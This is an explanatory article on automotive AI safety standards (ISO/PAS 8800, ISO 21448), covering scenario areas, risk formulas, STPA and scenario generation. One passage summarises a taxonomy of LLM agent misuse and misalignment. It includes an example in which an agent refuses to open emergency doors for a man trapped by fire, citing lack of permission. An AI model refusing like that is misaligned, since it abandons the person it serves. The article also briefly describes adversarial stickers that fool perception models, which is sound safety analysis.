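The document is broader than ISO 21448 in that it applies to an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance. ISO 21448 does not cover such a unit because it needs no awareness of the traffic situation. The document is narrower in that it leaves hazard analysis to engineers working on the whole vehicle. ISO considers AI too varied, and the field too fast-moving, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk, so each project has to build its own argument that its AI elements are safe.

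ISO plans to replace the document with a series of full international standards. It marked the 2024 edition "to be revised" (stage 90.92) on 10 February 2026. The following month it dropped a proposal to publish a second part as a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full standard. In the planned series, Part 1 covers vocabulary and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* covers general requirements. Both projects entered the committee's work programme at stage 20.00 on 7 October 2026. Later parts may add requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning.

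Two supporting reports have been under way since 2 June 2026. One applies ISO/PAS 8800 to use cases, and the other is ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

The scope of the new series mentions only "AI errors", whereas the 2024 document names three causes. A single term would suit engineers who want to start from the wrong output and look for its cause later. It could also obscure the difference between a corrupted memory cell and a model that has never learned to recognise a wheelchair, unless the requirements make that distinction.

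### Hard cases

Dirt on a camera lens is better read as a triggering condition, and the camera's inability to see through it as a performance insufficiency. The problem resembles a fault because the dirt degrades the images and cleaning restores them, but dirt on the road is foreseeable and the camera's electronics are working. ISO rightly puts the effects of weather under both standards, because the classification depends on the details. A broken washer pump is a fault, but if the developers never specified a way to detect a blocked lens, that is an insufficiency of specification.

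Mislabelled training data is easier to classify as a fault. If the labelling instructions say to mark every cyclist and a worker skips some, the worker has made a mistake much like a programmer's, and it affects every copy of the trained model. If the instructions never mention cyclists pushing their bicycles, workers may follow them perfectly and still produce harmful labels because the specification is incomplete. In both cases, the finished model may have the same weakness and run exactly as built. An analyst can therefore record both a systematic fault in the data and a performance insufficiency in the model without contradiction. ISO/PAS 8800 includes a safety analysis of the dataset, through which an engineer could find either problem.

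Errors introduced by compressing a model can be either faults or limitations. To fit a model into a car's computer, developers may store its parameters less precisely, or train a smaller model to imitate the larger one. Suppose the compressed model misses distant pedestrians that the original detected. This is a systematic fault if a bug in the conversion software caused it, but a performance insufficiency if the software worked properly and the loss came from compression itself. The second case is comparable to ISO's example of limited computing performance. Developers can use the original model as a reference by running both models on the same images and comparing the results. The August 2024 draft of ISO's AI document has entries on optimising parameters, on imitation training and on analysing such differences.

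A mistake on a rare object is the clearest example of a limitation among the five. In ISO's example of an uncommon road sign, the mistake comes from a gap in the specification if the developers left the sign out, and from a performance insufficiency if they included it but the model cannot recognise it. Learned perception often lacks a specification detailed enough to distinguish the two, but ISO 21448 covers both.

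A sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign can be a security problem or a SOTIF problem, depending on the intentions of the person who put it there. If someone designed the sticker to cause the misreading, it is an attack and falls under ISO/SAE 21434. A child's football sticker might cause the same misreading, and that would be a SOTIF problem. The weakness in the model can be the same in both cases. Nolte and colleagues trace it to the strongly nonlinear way these models turn inputs into outputs, which means that a slight change in an image can produce a very different output. Better training might help against both stickers, but the security team must also consider an attacker who searches for another sticker that works.

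### Malfunction, misuse and defect

AI safety researchers use some of the same words differently. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) divides unethical actions by agents built on language models into three groups. An action is "misuse" if the situation contains malicious content or someone has deliberately compromised the agent. If the situation is benign, the action is a "malfunction" when the agent is unreliable and "misalignment" when the agent works reliably.

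The malfunction category includes harm from hallucination, where a model makes up facts, and from poor generalisation to new situations. In one example, an agent is allowed to override a building's emergency doors only to protect human life. A man trapped by a fire asks it to open the door, and it refuses, saying it has no permission. Nothing has broken, so in ISO's terms this is a functional insufficiency. Yet the same category includes a case where a software update connects a command to the wrong function and the agent leaks a patient's record, which ISO would call a fault.

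Definitions of "misuse" differ almost as much. Chen and colleagues include malicious attacks, which ISO excludes. A reader who applies one field's definitions to the other will misclassify both attacks and misperceptions.

Khlaaf objects to AI researchers who equate safety with a system doing what its designers intend. By that definition, Uber's one-second pause in braking would count as safe, because Uber intended it.

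In US recall law, the word "defect" can cover both limitations and faults, because a defect can lie in a vehicle's performance as well as in its construction, components or materials. Cruise could therefore recall software in which its consultants had found no fault, and a manufacturer cannot avoid a recall merely by showing that every part worked as designed.

### What depends on the label

Whether engineers call a problem a fault or a limitation affects which remedy they choose during development. A second identical camera protects against the first one breaking, but if both feed the same model, it is likely to misread the same sign from either camera. The label also affects what evidence engineers collect. They need failure rates to estimate when a component will wear out, and tests in varied scenarios to find misperceptions. After an accident, investigators who find no fault may end an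 inquiry that should have gone on to examine the specification and the limits of the system's perception.

Once the car is on the road, whether a problem is called a fault or a limitation matters less to the response. ISO defines a fallback as what the driver or the system does after a failure or after detecting a functional insufficiency, and either problem may lead to the same result, such as a stop that reduces the risk. Detecting a limitation is the harder part. The car can readily notice when a dead radar stops sending data, but a perception system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle goes on sending data that look normal.

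## The four areas of scenarios

Developers cannot rely on a car to report its own misperceptions, so they have to find the situations that cause them. ISO 21448 organises this work around two questions about each scenario: do the developers know about it, and does it lead to hazardous behaviour? The answers divide scenarios into four areas:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
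| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the car. Approaching a slower vehicle with a low sun ahead may belong in area 2 for a car that relies on a camera, and in area 1 for a car that also has a good radar.

The literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out that a critical scenario can be unknown because it contains an unknown factor or because it combines familiar factors in a way nobody has considered. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. Any good training set contains stop signs, poles and pedestrians. When a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. But if a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

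*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises what the standard requires of developers for the two hazardous areas. For area 2, they must evaluate the risk of each scenario and change the function until hazardous behaviour is acceptably improbable. For area 3, they need a testing strategy and statistical evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. Developers therefore shrink area 2 by changing the system and area 3 by discovering the scenarios in it.

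*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aviation, rail and car industries, describes the explicit treatment of unknown unsafe scenarios as the scheme's original contribution. It adds that the system must stay reasonably available. Without that condition, a car could meet the safety goal by never being driven.

### The loop from specification to operation

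The standard sets out the work in clauses 5 to 13. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes the two main movements between areas. Identifying a hazard moves it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it moves it from area 2 to area 1. The table below applies the same idea to every clause.

| Clause | What developers do | Effect on the areas |
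|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specify the function, its operational design domain and its design | Determines which scenarios matter |
| 6 | Identify hazards and set acceptance criteria | 3 to 2 |
| 7 | Look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions | 3 to 2, and 4 to 1 |
| 8 | Modify the function | 2 to 1, or out of the domain |
| 9 | Plan verification and validation | None |
| 10 | Test known scenarios | Shows whether a scenario belongs in 1 or 2 |
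| 11 | Explore unknown scenarios | 3 to 2, and 4 to 1 |
| 12 | Evaluate the remaining risk and decide on release | None |
| 13 | Monitor the function in use | 3 to 2 |

The clauses form a loop because clause 8 leads back to clause 5. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), developers go to clause 8 whenever analysis or testing shows that the risk does not meet the acceptance criteria. They then update the specification and evaluate the changed system again.

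In its 2021 draft, ISO tied clause 10 to area 2 and clause 11 to area 3 by name. The final headings refer only to "known scenarios" and "unknown scenarios". The change makes sense because a tester who tries a new scenario cannot tell beforehand whether the car will handle it.

Scenarios can also move from a safe area to a hazardous one. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that developers may have to reconsider the risk after release if traffic rules or the environment change. For example, a new type of road sign could move a junction from area 1 to area 3 even if the car has not changed.

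*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises the loop's premise that developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. It argues that a car also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly takes it outside its operational design domain. Such a response could make scenarios still in area 3 less dangerous, even if no one has discovered them.

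### The risk formula

The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, which says little about their risk. To compare risks, developers need to know how often each scenario occurs and what happens when it does. The total risk is a sum over all scenarios:

R = Σ (f × b × h × v)

Here *f* is how often the car meets the scenario, *b* is the chance that it then behaves hazardously, *h* is the chance that this behaviour causes harm, and *v* is the severity of the harm.

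Developers can estimate *f* from recorded driving. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines exposure as the expected number of encounters with a category of scenario per hour of driving. Its method labels recordings with tags such as "braking" or "leading vehicle", searches for the combination of tags that describes the category, and counts the matches.

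ISO's own worked example in an annex has no sum. It multiplies the rate of one hazardous behaviour by three probabilities: that the surroundings make the behaviour dangerous, that nobody regains control, and that the harm reaches a given severity. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* objects that the same harm can usually arise in several ways. In its truck example, the falling ice can hit the car because the car follows too closely or swerves badly. The paper therefore adds up every known combination of triggering condition *T*, hazardous behaviour *B* and hazardous event *E* that could lead to harm *H*:

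P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B given T) × P(E given B and T) × P(H given E, B and T)

The sum is an upper limit because it counts a case twice if two combinations occur together. It is valid only if all harm comes from combinations the developers have identified. It therefore leaves out Area 3, which needs the separate statistical methods described in a later section.

The factors in the formula are also hard to measure. A car whose software favours motorways meets more trucks, so the frequency of a scenario depends partly on that software. Triggering conditions are also more common in some scenarios than in others, and ISO requires developers to account for this before they argue that low exposure means low risk. Fog, for example, makes a camera less reliable and a queue of stopped cars more likely, so multiplying the average frequency of queues by the camera's average error rate would underestimate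 the danger.

The standard lets developers evaluate risk qualitatively, so they can comply without calculating any of this. The formula is still useful for checking a qualitative argument, as a small example shows.

### An example with six scenarios

Suppose a car could encounter only six scenarios. The numbers below are invented. Frequency is per million hours of driving, and severity is 10 points for a serious injury and 100 for a death.

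| Scenario | Area | Frequency | Chance of hazardous behaviour | Chance of harm | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes on a dry, straight road | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Slower car ahead against a low sun | 2 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Road sign on a bend that resembles a vehicle | 2 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 |
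| Pedestrian in a reflective costume | 3 | 1 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 2 |
| Overturned lorry with its roof towards the car | 3 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Carnival float | 4 | 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 | 10 | Almost 0 |

The total is 14.01 points. Areas 2 and 3 contain two scenarios each, but area 2 accounts for 11 points and area 3 for 3.

The developers know only the scenarios in the first three rows, so they calculate a risk of 11.01. Then a test driver meets a pedestrian in a reflective costume, and the car fails to brake. The scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and the developers' estimate rises to 13.01. The true risk stays at 14.01 until they change something, because the car will respond to the next such pedestrian as before. If they retrain the model and cut the chance of hazardous behaviour from 1 in 5 to 1 in 500, the true risk drops to 12.03.

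Researchers working on a small mobile robot took the first of these steps. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes AI agents that generate difficult scenarios for a robot moving around an arena. In some scenarios, an obstacle blocked the way and the robot had to reverse, but it had no rear-facing lidar and could hit a wall. The researchers count finding these scenarios as a move from area 3 to area 2. The robot's developers still have to decide how to mitigate the problem, for instance by using the scenarios in further training.

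The low sun contributes more risk than the other five scenarios together, because the car meets it so often. Making the car ten times more reliable in that scenario would reduce the risk by 9 points. Finding both scenarios in area 3 and eliminating their risk would reduce it by only 3. A team that measured its progress by the number of scenarios it discovered might therefore work on the wrong problem.

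Real roads present many more rare scenarios than the example does. Koopman argues that each may be very unlikely, but that their combined risk is too large to ignore. If the car in the example faced another hundred unlisted scenarios worth half a point each, they would add 50 points and area 3 would dominate the total. Whether common or rare scenarios matter more is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between cars.

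Rare scenarios can also be unusually severe. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) cites US crash statistics in which collisions between vehicles travelling in opposite directions make up about 2% of crashes. About 3.23% of these collisions are fatal, a much higher share than for more common types of crash.

### Who does not know?

"Unknown" can mean unknown to the engineers, to the vehicle or to the machine-learned model, a distinction Madala and Do draw in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). A model trained on data without pedestrians in a certain type of clothing may fail to recognise them, even though every engineer has seen such clothes. The vehicle may still detect these pedestrians with its lidar but ignore them because its software gives priority to the camera. Conversely, a model can generalise correctly to an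 object that none of the engineers had thought of.

The same scenario may fall into different areas for different people within one company. The Cruise staff who dismissed the San Francisco scenario as an "insane hypothetical" had at least heard of it, but this did not lead to a safer design. Madala and Do would call the scenario an "unknown known" for the engineers, meaning something within their knowledge that they overlooked, whether deliberately or not.

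Madala and Do recommend analysing the unknowns from all three points of view. This is good advice for finding problems, but a company also needs a single rule for its records. The most practical rule is to count a scenario as known once the development team has written it down and evaluated the car's response. ISO allows for this by noting that an insufficiency can be known or unknown "at a given point" in the system's life. Under this rule, the "insane hypothetical" stays in area 3 until somebody analyses it.

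### How many scenarios are there?

The number of scenarios in an area depends on how finely the developers divide them. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) gives the example of a car driving through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. Engineers call a description with ranges instead of exact values a logical scenario. This one contains 205 concrete scenarios in steps of 1 km/h and 16,441 in steps of 0.1 km/h. The paper also points out that the standard provides no metric for the size of the hazardous set.

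One alternative is to measure volume. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) multiplies the ranges of all the parameters to obtain the volume of the scenario space, then measures the share of it that the developers have verified. Dividing the parameters into smaller steps doesn't change this share, but choosing different parameters does. For example, speeds from 0 to 50 km/h make up half of the range from 0 to 100 km/h, but only a quarter of that range when it is expressed as kinetic energy.

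Weighting each scenario by its frequency works better. If the developers in the example split the overturned lorry into ten scenarios by roof colour, area 3 grows from 2 scenarios to 11, but its risk stays at 3 points because the ten new frequencies add up to the old one. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) similarly weights each general scenario by its exposure and each concrete version of it by its probability. However, it also sets a separate maximum rate of harm for each general scenario. A developer could get around such a limit by splitting a failing scenario into ten parts that each pass, so there should also be a limit on the total.

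Dividing scenarios too coarsely also causes problems. *When and How Severely* (2026) studied AI models that drive using camera images and language by adding noise to their sensor data. A single noise limit for all conditions was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios. According to the paper, two kinds of disturbance can also cause the same average error in the car's path while one causes severe failures more often. Developers should therefore split a scenario when its parts differ in risk, but have little reason to do so otherwise.

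### When is a scenario hazardous?

Sorting scenarios into the four areas means classing each one as hazardous or not, but a car may handle the same scenario safely 999 times and dangerously once, so any dividing line is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose the developers call a scenario hazardous if the chance of hazardous behaviour is at least 1 in 10,000, and they improve the car until the chance in the low sun is just below that. The low-sun scenario moves to area 1, but it still contributes almost a full point of risk, about as much as the road sign that remains in area 2.

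ISO's stated goals avoid part of this problem because they call for reducing a probability to an acceptable level. The areas then summarize the probabilities, which the developers keep. Czarnecki and Kuwajima show how to set such a level for a perception model whose errors are dangerous only when they last. They start from a dangerous action by the car, such as an interruption in braking, and work backwards to the patterns of error that could cause it. In one such pattern, the model misses an obstacle for too much of the time as the car approaches. The developers can then limit how often the pattern may occur.

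*CUBICS* (2026) divides the operational design domain into situations. For each one, it gives a statistical guarantee about the model's behaviour and estimates how often the situation occurs, updating both continuously with new observations. This removes the need for a sharp boundary, but the guarantees can still be misleading if a situation includes conditions in which the model behaves very differently.

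### What happens after retraining?

Retraining changes a model's parameters and therefore its response to scenarios it used to handle well. A scenario can then leave area 1 without anyone noticing. It is effectively in area 3 at that point, because the developers know the scenario but don't know that it has become hazardous. If a new test reveals the problem, the scenario belongs in area 2.

The evidence for this is partly indirect. Henriksson and colleagues trained four image classifiers, saving each one at regular intervals, and accuracy varied widely during the first half of training. They note that small changes in a network can drastically alter its output. But they were training new models on small pictures of everyday objects, so their results do not show how often retraining a finished driving model makes it worse. Koopman adds that retraining may not fix the problem it targets. He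 cites a *Wired* report on a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its driverless taxis to stop for school buses.

The usual safeguard is to rerun tests of known scenarios after every change. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* proposes running them during training as well and requiring the robot to pass the scenarios at each stage before it moves to the next.

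Repeated tests catch large deteriorations more easily than small ones. Suppose the retraining that fixed the reflective costume problem also raised the chance of hazardous behaviour when a car ahead brakes on a dry, straight road, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000. The retraining removes about 2 points in the costume scenario but adds about 10 in the braking scenario. If the developers repeat the braking test 1,000 times, they have only about a 1% chance of seeing any hazardous behaviour. Common scenarios therefore need by far the most repetitions, even though they look the least interesting. Scenarios in area 4 can deteriorate in the same way, but the developers have no tests for them to repeat.

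## Finding triggering conditions before release

A test can repeat only a scenario that somebody has already described, so developers need a way to find, before release, the conditions in which a car with no broken parts would behave hazardously. Clauses 6 and 7 of ISO 21448 cover this search.

In a detailed example published by the US government, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied the 2019 specification to a generic "highway chauffeur", a Level 3 system for divided highways. They wrote *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator.

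### Hazards and their evaluation

A SOTIF analysis starts much like an analysis of faults. Analysts list the dangerous things the whole vehicle could do, such as leaving its lane, and pair each with a situation in which it could happen, such as driving on a highway with people on the shoulder. To make the list, they can use a hazard and operability study, in which they apply prompts such as "too late" or "not at all" to each of the vehicle's functions.

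The hazards are often the same in both kinds of analysis. Becker and colleagues kept all but one of the hazards from an earlier fault analysis of automated lane centring. They dropped the unexpected loss of lane centring because it arises only from an electrical or electronic failure.

The two analyses differ more in what analysts need to know at the start. Fault analysts can begin before anyone has chosen the sensors, but SOTIF analysts need to know the types of sensor and the main algorithms, because each technology has its own limits. When developers later select a particular camera or radar, they may introduce new limits and have to repeat part of the analysis.

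The risk evaluation is also simpler because it omits the grades that ISO 26262 assigns. Analysts investigate any hazardous event that could cause harm and that people could not easily control.

This is a coarse filter. Becker and colleagues evaluated 20 hazardous events, and all 20 passed. They used crash records to judge whether an event could injure someone, but the records were not enough to support the score for seven events. They had no data on controllability, so they assumed that the driver was not paying attention and could not intervene in time. That assumption is sensible for a Level 3 system, but it meant that the evaluation did not narrow the search.

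Under the 2022 standard, developers also set acceptance criteria at this stage, which can define what behaviour counts as hazardous. ISO gives the example of a lane-keeping system that steers when it should not. Developers can compare the sideways movement with that caused by a gust of wind, which drivers are known to be able to control, and limit the system's steering accordingly.

### Two directions of search

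Once the analysts have a list of hazards, they can look for causes in two ways. One is to start from a known limit and look for conditions that expose it. A camera has a limited field of view, so an analyst looks for situations where something important could be outside it, such as a vehicle in the next lane during a lane change. A film of water on a radar's cover can weaken or block its signal, so the analyst adds heavy rain and spray to the list of conditions. The limit may also lie outside the electronics. ISO mentions the optical properties of the windscreen in front of a camera and vibration where a sensor is mounted.

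The other way is to start from a hazardous behaviour and work back to its causes. When lane markings are missing, a highway chauffeur may follow the vehicle ahead instead. An analyst who starts from "the car leaves its lane" can work back to a case in which the car follows a vehicle that is swerving or leaving the road. Becker and colleagues found this case using the US government's categories for recording fatal crashes, which include erratic driving.

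A search that worked forwards from the sensors' limits could easily have missed the swerving vehicle, because the camera and radar may track it perfectly. The weakness is an insufficiency of specification in the rule that makes the car follow that vehicle. Working backwards is better suited to finding such rules. Working forwards is better for physical limits that the sensor's maker has already documented, and less useful for a learned detector, whose limits may be undocumented.

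### STPA on an emergency brake

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) divides the backward search into four steps, done in a fixed order. The example here is an invented emergency brake that must tell a pedestrian from a shadow. The problem is realistic, as Becker and colleagues list shadows among the conditions that may affect a camera's ability to detect vehicles and other objects.

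The first step is to define the losses and hazards. The loss to prevent is death or injury. Two hazards could lead to it: the car gets too close to a pedestrian in its path, or it brakes sharply for no reason with another vehicle close behind.

**Step 2: draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who or what controls what, and what information comes back. Here, a brake controller sends commands to the brakes. A camera feeds a learned detector, which reports possible pedestrians with a confidence between 0 and 1. The developers know that the detector sometimes mistakes shadows for people, so they have added a filter that passes on a detection only after five consecutive images with a confidence of at least 0.7.

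The controller also has a process model, its internal picture of the situation. Here the model covers whether there is a pedestrian ahead, how far away the pedestrian is and how fast the car is going. The controller brakes when, according to this model, the car would otherwise hit a pedestrian.

**Step 3: identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst considers when it would be dangerous to give it or not to give it.

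| Command to brake | Circumstances in which this is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Not given | A pedestrian is in the car's path |
| Given | There is only a shadow ahead, and another vehicle is close behind |
| Given too late | The car can no longer stop before it reaches the pedestrian |
| Ended too soon | The pedestrian is still in the car's path |

**Step 4 is to find loss scenarios**, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about. In one scenario for the first row of the table, a pedestrian in a dark coat crosses a road where a row of trees casts bands of shade. The detector reports her with a confidence of 0.8 in the sun and 0.5 in the shade. The strips of sunlight are half a metre wide and she walks at 1.4 metres per second, so she spends about 0.36 seconds in each. The camera takes ten images a second, so the detector never reports a high confidence in more than four images in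 a row, which is too few for the filter to pass her on.

The controller does not brake because its process model represents the road as empty. Yet the camera's images are sharp, the filter has counted correctly, and the controller has applied its rule to the information it had, so an engineer who tested each part against its requirements could find no fault.

In ISO's terms, the triggering condition is a pedestrian in dark clothes who crosses alternating light and shade. The detector's low confidence when the pedestrian is in shade is a performance insufficiency. The requirement for five consecutive images is an insufficiency of specification, because even a short gap makes the system discard good evidence. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness.

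Relaxing the filter is the obvious remedy, but it will also make the car brake for more shadows. STPA shows this conflict by listing both errors in the same table. It does not show how often either would happen, so the developers still need measurements to choose the filter setting. Step 4 also depends on somebody thinking of the trees.

Some loss scenarios for the same unsafe action involve a fault, such as a broken camera cable. Becker and colleagues suggest that engineers can run a single STPA for both fields, then send the scenarios caused by failures to the functional safety team and the rest to the SOTIF team. This would avoid some of the problems of separate analyses.

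A person can also be a controller with a wrong process model. A driver who thinks an assistance function is on when it is off may rely on it to steer. Becker and colleagues modelled the driver this way and looked for errors in recognising the situation, judging what to do and carrying it out.

### The highway chauffeur study

The analysed system had cameras, radars, satellite positioning with maps, and nine algorithms that turned the data into a path. The analysis covered only lane centring and lane changes at constant speed, and left out slip roads and junctions. It was done entirely on paper, with no simulation or driving tests.

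The analysis produced four hazards:

- the car leaves its lane or the road while the system is engaged;
- it changes lanes into an occupied or obstructed space;
- it does not complete a lane change and stays between lanes;
- the system interferes with a more important safety system, such as automatic emergency braking.

It also produced 81 "triggering events", the 2019 term for triggering conditions. Of these, 59 concerned the limits of the system and 22 concerned the driver and the controls:

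| Where the problem arises | Triggering events |
|---|---|
| Camera | 10 |
| Radar | 6 |
| Satellite positioning and maps | 4 |
| Algorithms | 35 |
| System as a whole | 4 |
| Driver interface | 12 |
| Driver's recognition, judgement and actions | 10 |

The algorithms account for more of the list than all the sensors and maps combined, so even a team with excellent sensors would still have to deal with most of the entries. But the counts do not measure risk, because the study did not estimate how often any of the events occurs.

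Many of the 81 entries would not count as triggering conditions under the 2022 definitions. One entry, for example, is that the software may misjudge the amount of free space in the next lane. This describes a wrong output but not the road conditions that would produce it, so a tester could not build a scenario from it without further analysis. The entry about radar failing to detect motorcycles and other thin vehicles is more useful because it includes both the limit and something that exposes it.

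The amount of detail varies because the 2019 specification gave no clear guidance on it. The specification's examples range from "special road conditions" that confuse a radar to heavy woollen coats that affect ultrasonic sensors. Becker and colleagues mostly chose broad entries and showed how to divide one of them. They split "The camera may not detect lane markings with low contrast" into separate cases for raised reflective markers, a change from asphalt to concrete, and the short markings used at roadworks. Dividing every entry this way would have produced many more than 81.

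Lists made by hand also contain mistakes. Four entries refer to a hazard "H6", although the final list of hazards ends at H4. The label is presumably left over from an earlier version, in which the analysts counted two kinds of driver misuse as hazards before reclassifying them as triggering events. The mistake is small, but in a real project an engineer has to be able to trace each condition to the hazard it can cause.

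### What scenario generators leave out

Analysts can write down dozens of conditions by hand, but tests need exact speeds, distances and positions. Scenario generators supply them automatically, and some also look for combinations that nobody has thought of. Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed research on such generators published before 2023. They collected 892 articles, of which 159 were relevant, and found five main techniques:

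- data-driven generation, which reconstructs or varies recorded traffic;
- optimisation, which adjusts a scenario step by step to make it more dangerous, for instance by shrinking the space in which the car can drive;
- combination, which assembles scenarios systematically from small building blocks;
- expert design, which relies on knowledge such as traffic rules;
- random generation, which few articles used.

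They derived two requirements from the standard. The scenarios should cover the whole operational design domain and foreseeable misuse, and should help reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios. No technique met both requirements.

Many generators concentrated on other road users and varied the road itself much less. Every automated approach left out something that a car could plausibly meet. The reviewers list gravel, snow, motorbikes, yellow lane markings and a traffic light with a defective bulb among the missing elements. Some may be missing because the simulation software could not represent them, in which case a better search method would not help. Experts can add such things by hand, but not at the scale that testing requires.

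Optimisation is good at finding dangerous scenarios for a particular car, but it can get stuck on variations of one problem. Combination explores a wider range of scenarios but does not target dangerous ones. Recorded traffic is realistic but contains only situations the recording vehicles encountered. Birkemeyer and colleagues therefore recommend using the techniques together, and call for a way to measure the quality of a set of scenarios however it was made.

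Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, examined 51 papers from 2018 to 2023 and still listed frameworks for modelling scenarios and generating test cases as future work, which suggests that the problem remained open. They describe one method that combines building blocks with sampled values, but it depends on experts to choose the parameters, so it will omit any condition they leave out, such as gravel.

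### Language models as aids

Language models might supply some of this missing knowledge, since they have learned from descriptions of many situations. Researchers have tried using them to describe risks in known scenes and to propose new scenarios.

In *DriveSOTIF*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) added captions, questions and answers to 1,114 images from an existing collection of difficult traffic scenes, with problems such as fog, glare and unusual objects. Some questions were simple, such as how many objects of a certain type there were, while others were about the perception risk and what action to recommend. AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote the text. Another agent checked it, and people then reviewed it.

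The finished dataset has 5,570 questions and 55,700 answers. (The paper describes ten questions per image, but the totals imply five.) Huang and colleagues used 80% of the data to further train, or fine-tune, smaller models that accept both images and text, and kept the rest for testing. They report that fine-tuning improved the models' responses and that the models also correctly handled difficult real scenes from Canada and China.

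The scores are weak evidence of safety. They measure how closely an answer's wording matches reference answers, so an answer could score well even if it left out the word "not". The reference answers came from GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, so a high score shows agreement with two models that are now old. Each question also concerns a single still image, which would make the pedestrian among the trees hard to recognise as a problem, because the danger comes from how the detector's confidence changes over time.

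Huang and colleagues say the dataset is relatively small because such scenes are rare and hard to collect. They also chose images that people had already identified as difficult. The models could help analysts search recorded driving for similar scenes, but the benchmark does not test whether the models can find a new kind of problem.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, from October 2026, describes a system that does look for new problems. It generates layouts for the small mobile robot mentioned earlier, which has to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting anything. The search is a loop:

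1. A language model receives descriptions of the robot, its arena and the safety requirements, and writes four scenarios.
2. A different language model criticises each scenario, and the first one revises it.
3. A simulator runs the scenarios and records how the robot performs.
4. If the robot does badly, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it writes scenarios unlike the recent ones.

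Performance counts as bad if the success score is 45 or less, there are more than 24 crashes, or fewer than 75% of the tiles are visited on average. This rule combines a wide search with a closer look at known weaknesses, much as Birkemeyer and colleagues recommended. The researchers used two models because a single model tended to approve its own work. Everything runs on one laptop, so a company can keep its safety data private. The researchers report that the system found more edge cases and hazards than baseline techniques.

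The researchers already knew that the robot had no rear lidar, so they had penalised reversing during training. The system found layouts that forced the robot to reverse, which made this a forward search, from a known limit to the conditions that expose it.

The scenarios contain only a starting position, tiles and obstacles, so the system cannot discover a problem with fog, glare or a moving person unless someone adds them to the format. The small models tended to repeat the same themes and could keep only short descriptions of recent scenarios in memory. When the robot does badly, the score alone does not show whether its lidar or its navigation is at fault, so the researchers have to group the results afterwards to work out the triggering condition.

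### Why the list is never complete

Analysts looking for broken parts can work through a parts list, but no such list exists for everything a vehicle might encounter on the road. Becker and colleagues compiled 210 variables to describe driving situations, from crosswinds to pedestrians on an expressway, and they expect analysts to add more. Those 210 alone can form 21,945 pairs and more than 1.5 million groups of three. Many of these combinations are impossible and most are probably harmless, but there are too many to check by hand.

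The list also goes out of date when the car changes, even without retraining. For example, a stricter filter for shadows can make the car miss a pedestrian. Becker and colleagues note that developers may have to restart their search for unknown scenarios after such a change.

Developers also struggle to know when to stop searching. The 2019 specification left them to choose and justify the length of their tests, which experts interviewed for the study generally regarded as a gap. When a search stops finding dangerous conditions, it may have found them all, or only those it was able to find. The robot's scenario generator could produce reassuring results for a year without ever generating a scenario with fog.

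Developers can discover that their list of triggering conditions is incomplete. Becker and colleagues, drawing on work by Koopman and Wagner, separate driving meant to find new scenarios from driving meant to demonstrate safety. If many new hazardous scenarios still turn up during the demonstration, either the developers need to go back to collecting data and requirements, or another part of their validation is flawed.

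## Performance limits of machine-learned perception

In the highway chauffeur study, algorithms accounted for more triggering events than the sensors and maps combined. Developers of a trained detector usually cannot predict which images it will get wrong, but they know more about why it makes mistakes when nothing has broken.

A trained detector repeats its errors on the same image, so they are not random in the way that a component failure is. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, nevertheless defines a probability of failure for such a model:

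P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x that the model gets wrong

Here P(x) is how often the input x occurs. The randomness comes from what appears in front of the camera, so the same detector can have different failure rates in summer and winter. A model therefore has the kind of failure rate that Khlaaf says software lacks, but only for a stated mix of inputs.

### Why a trained detector misperceives

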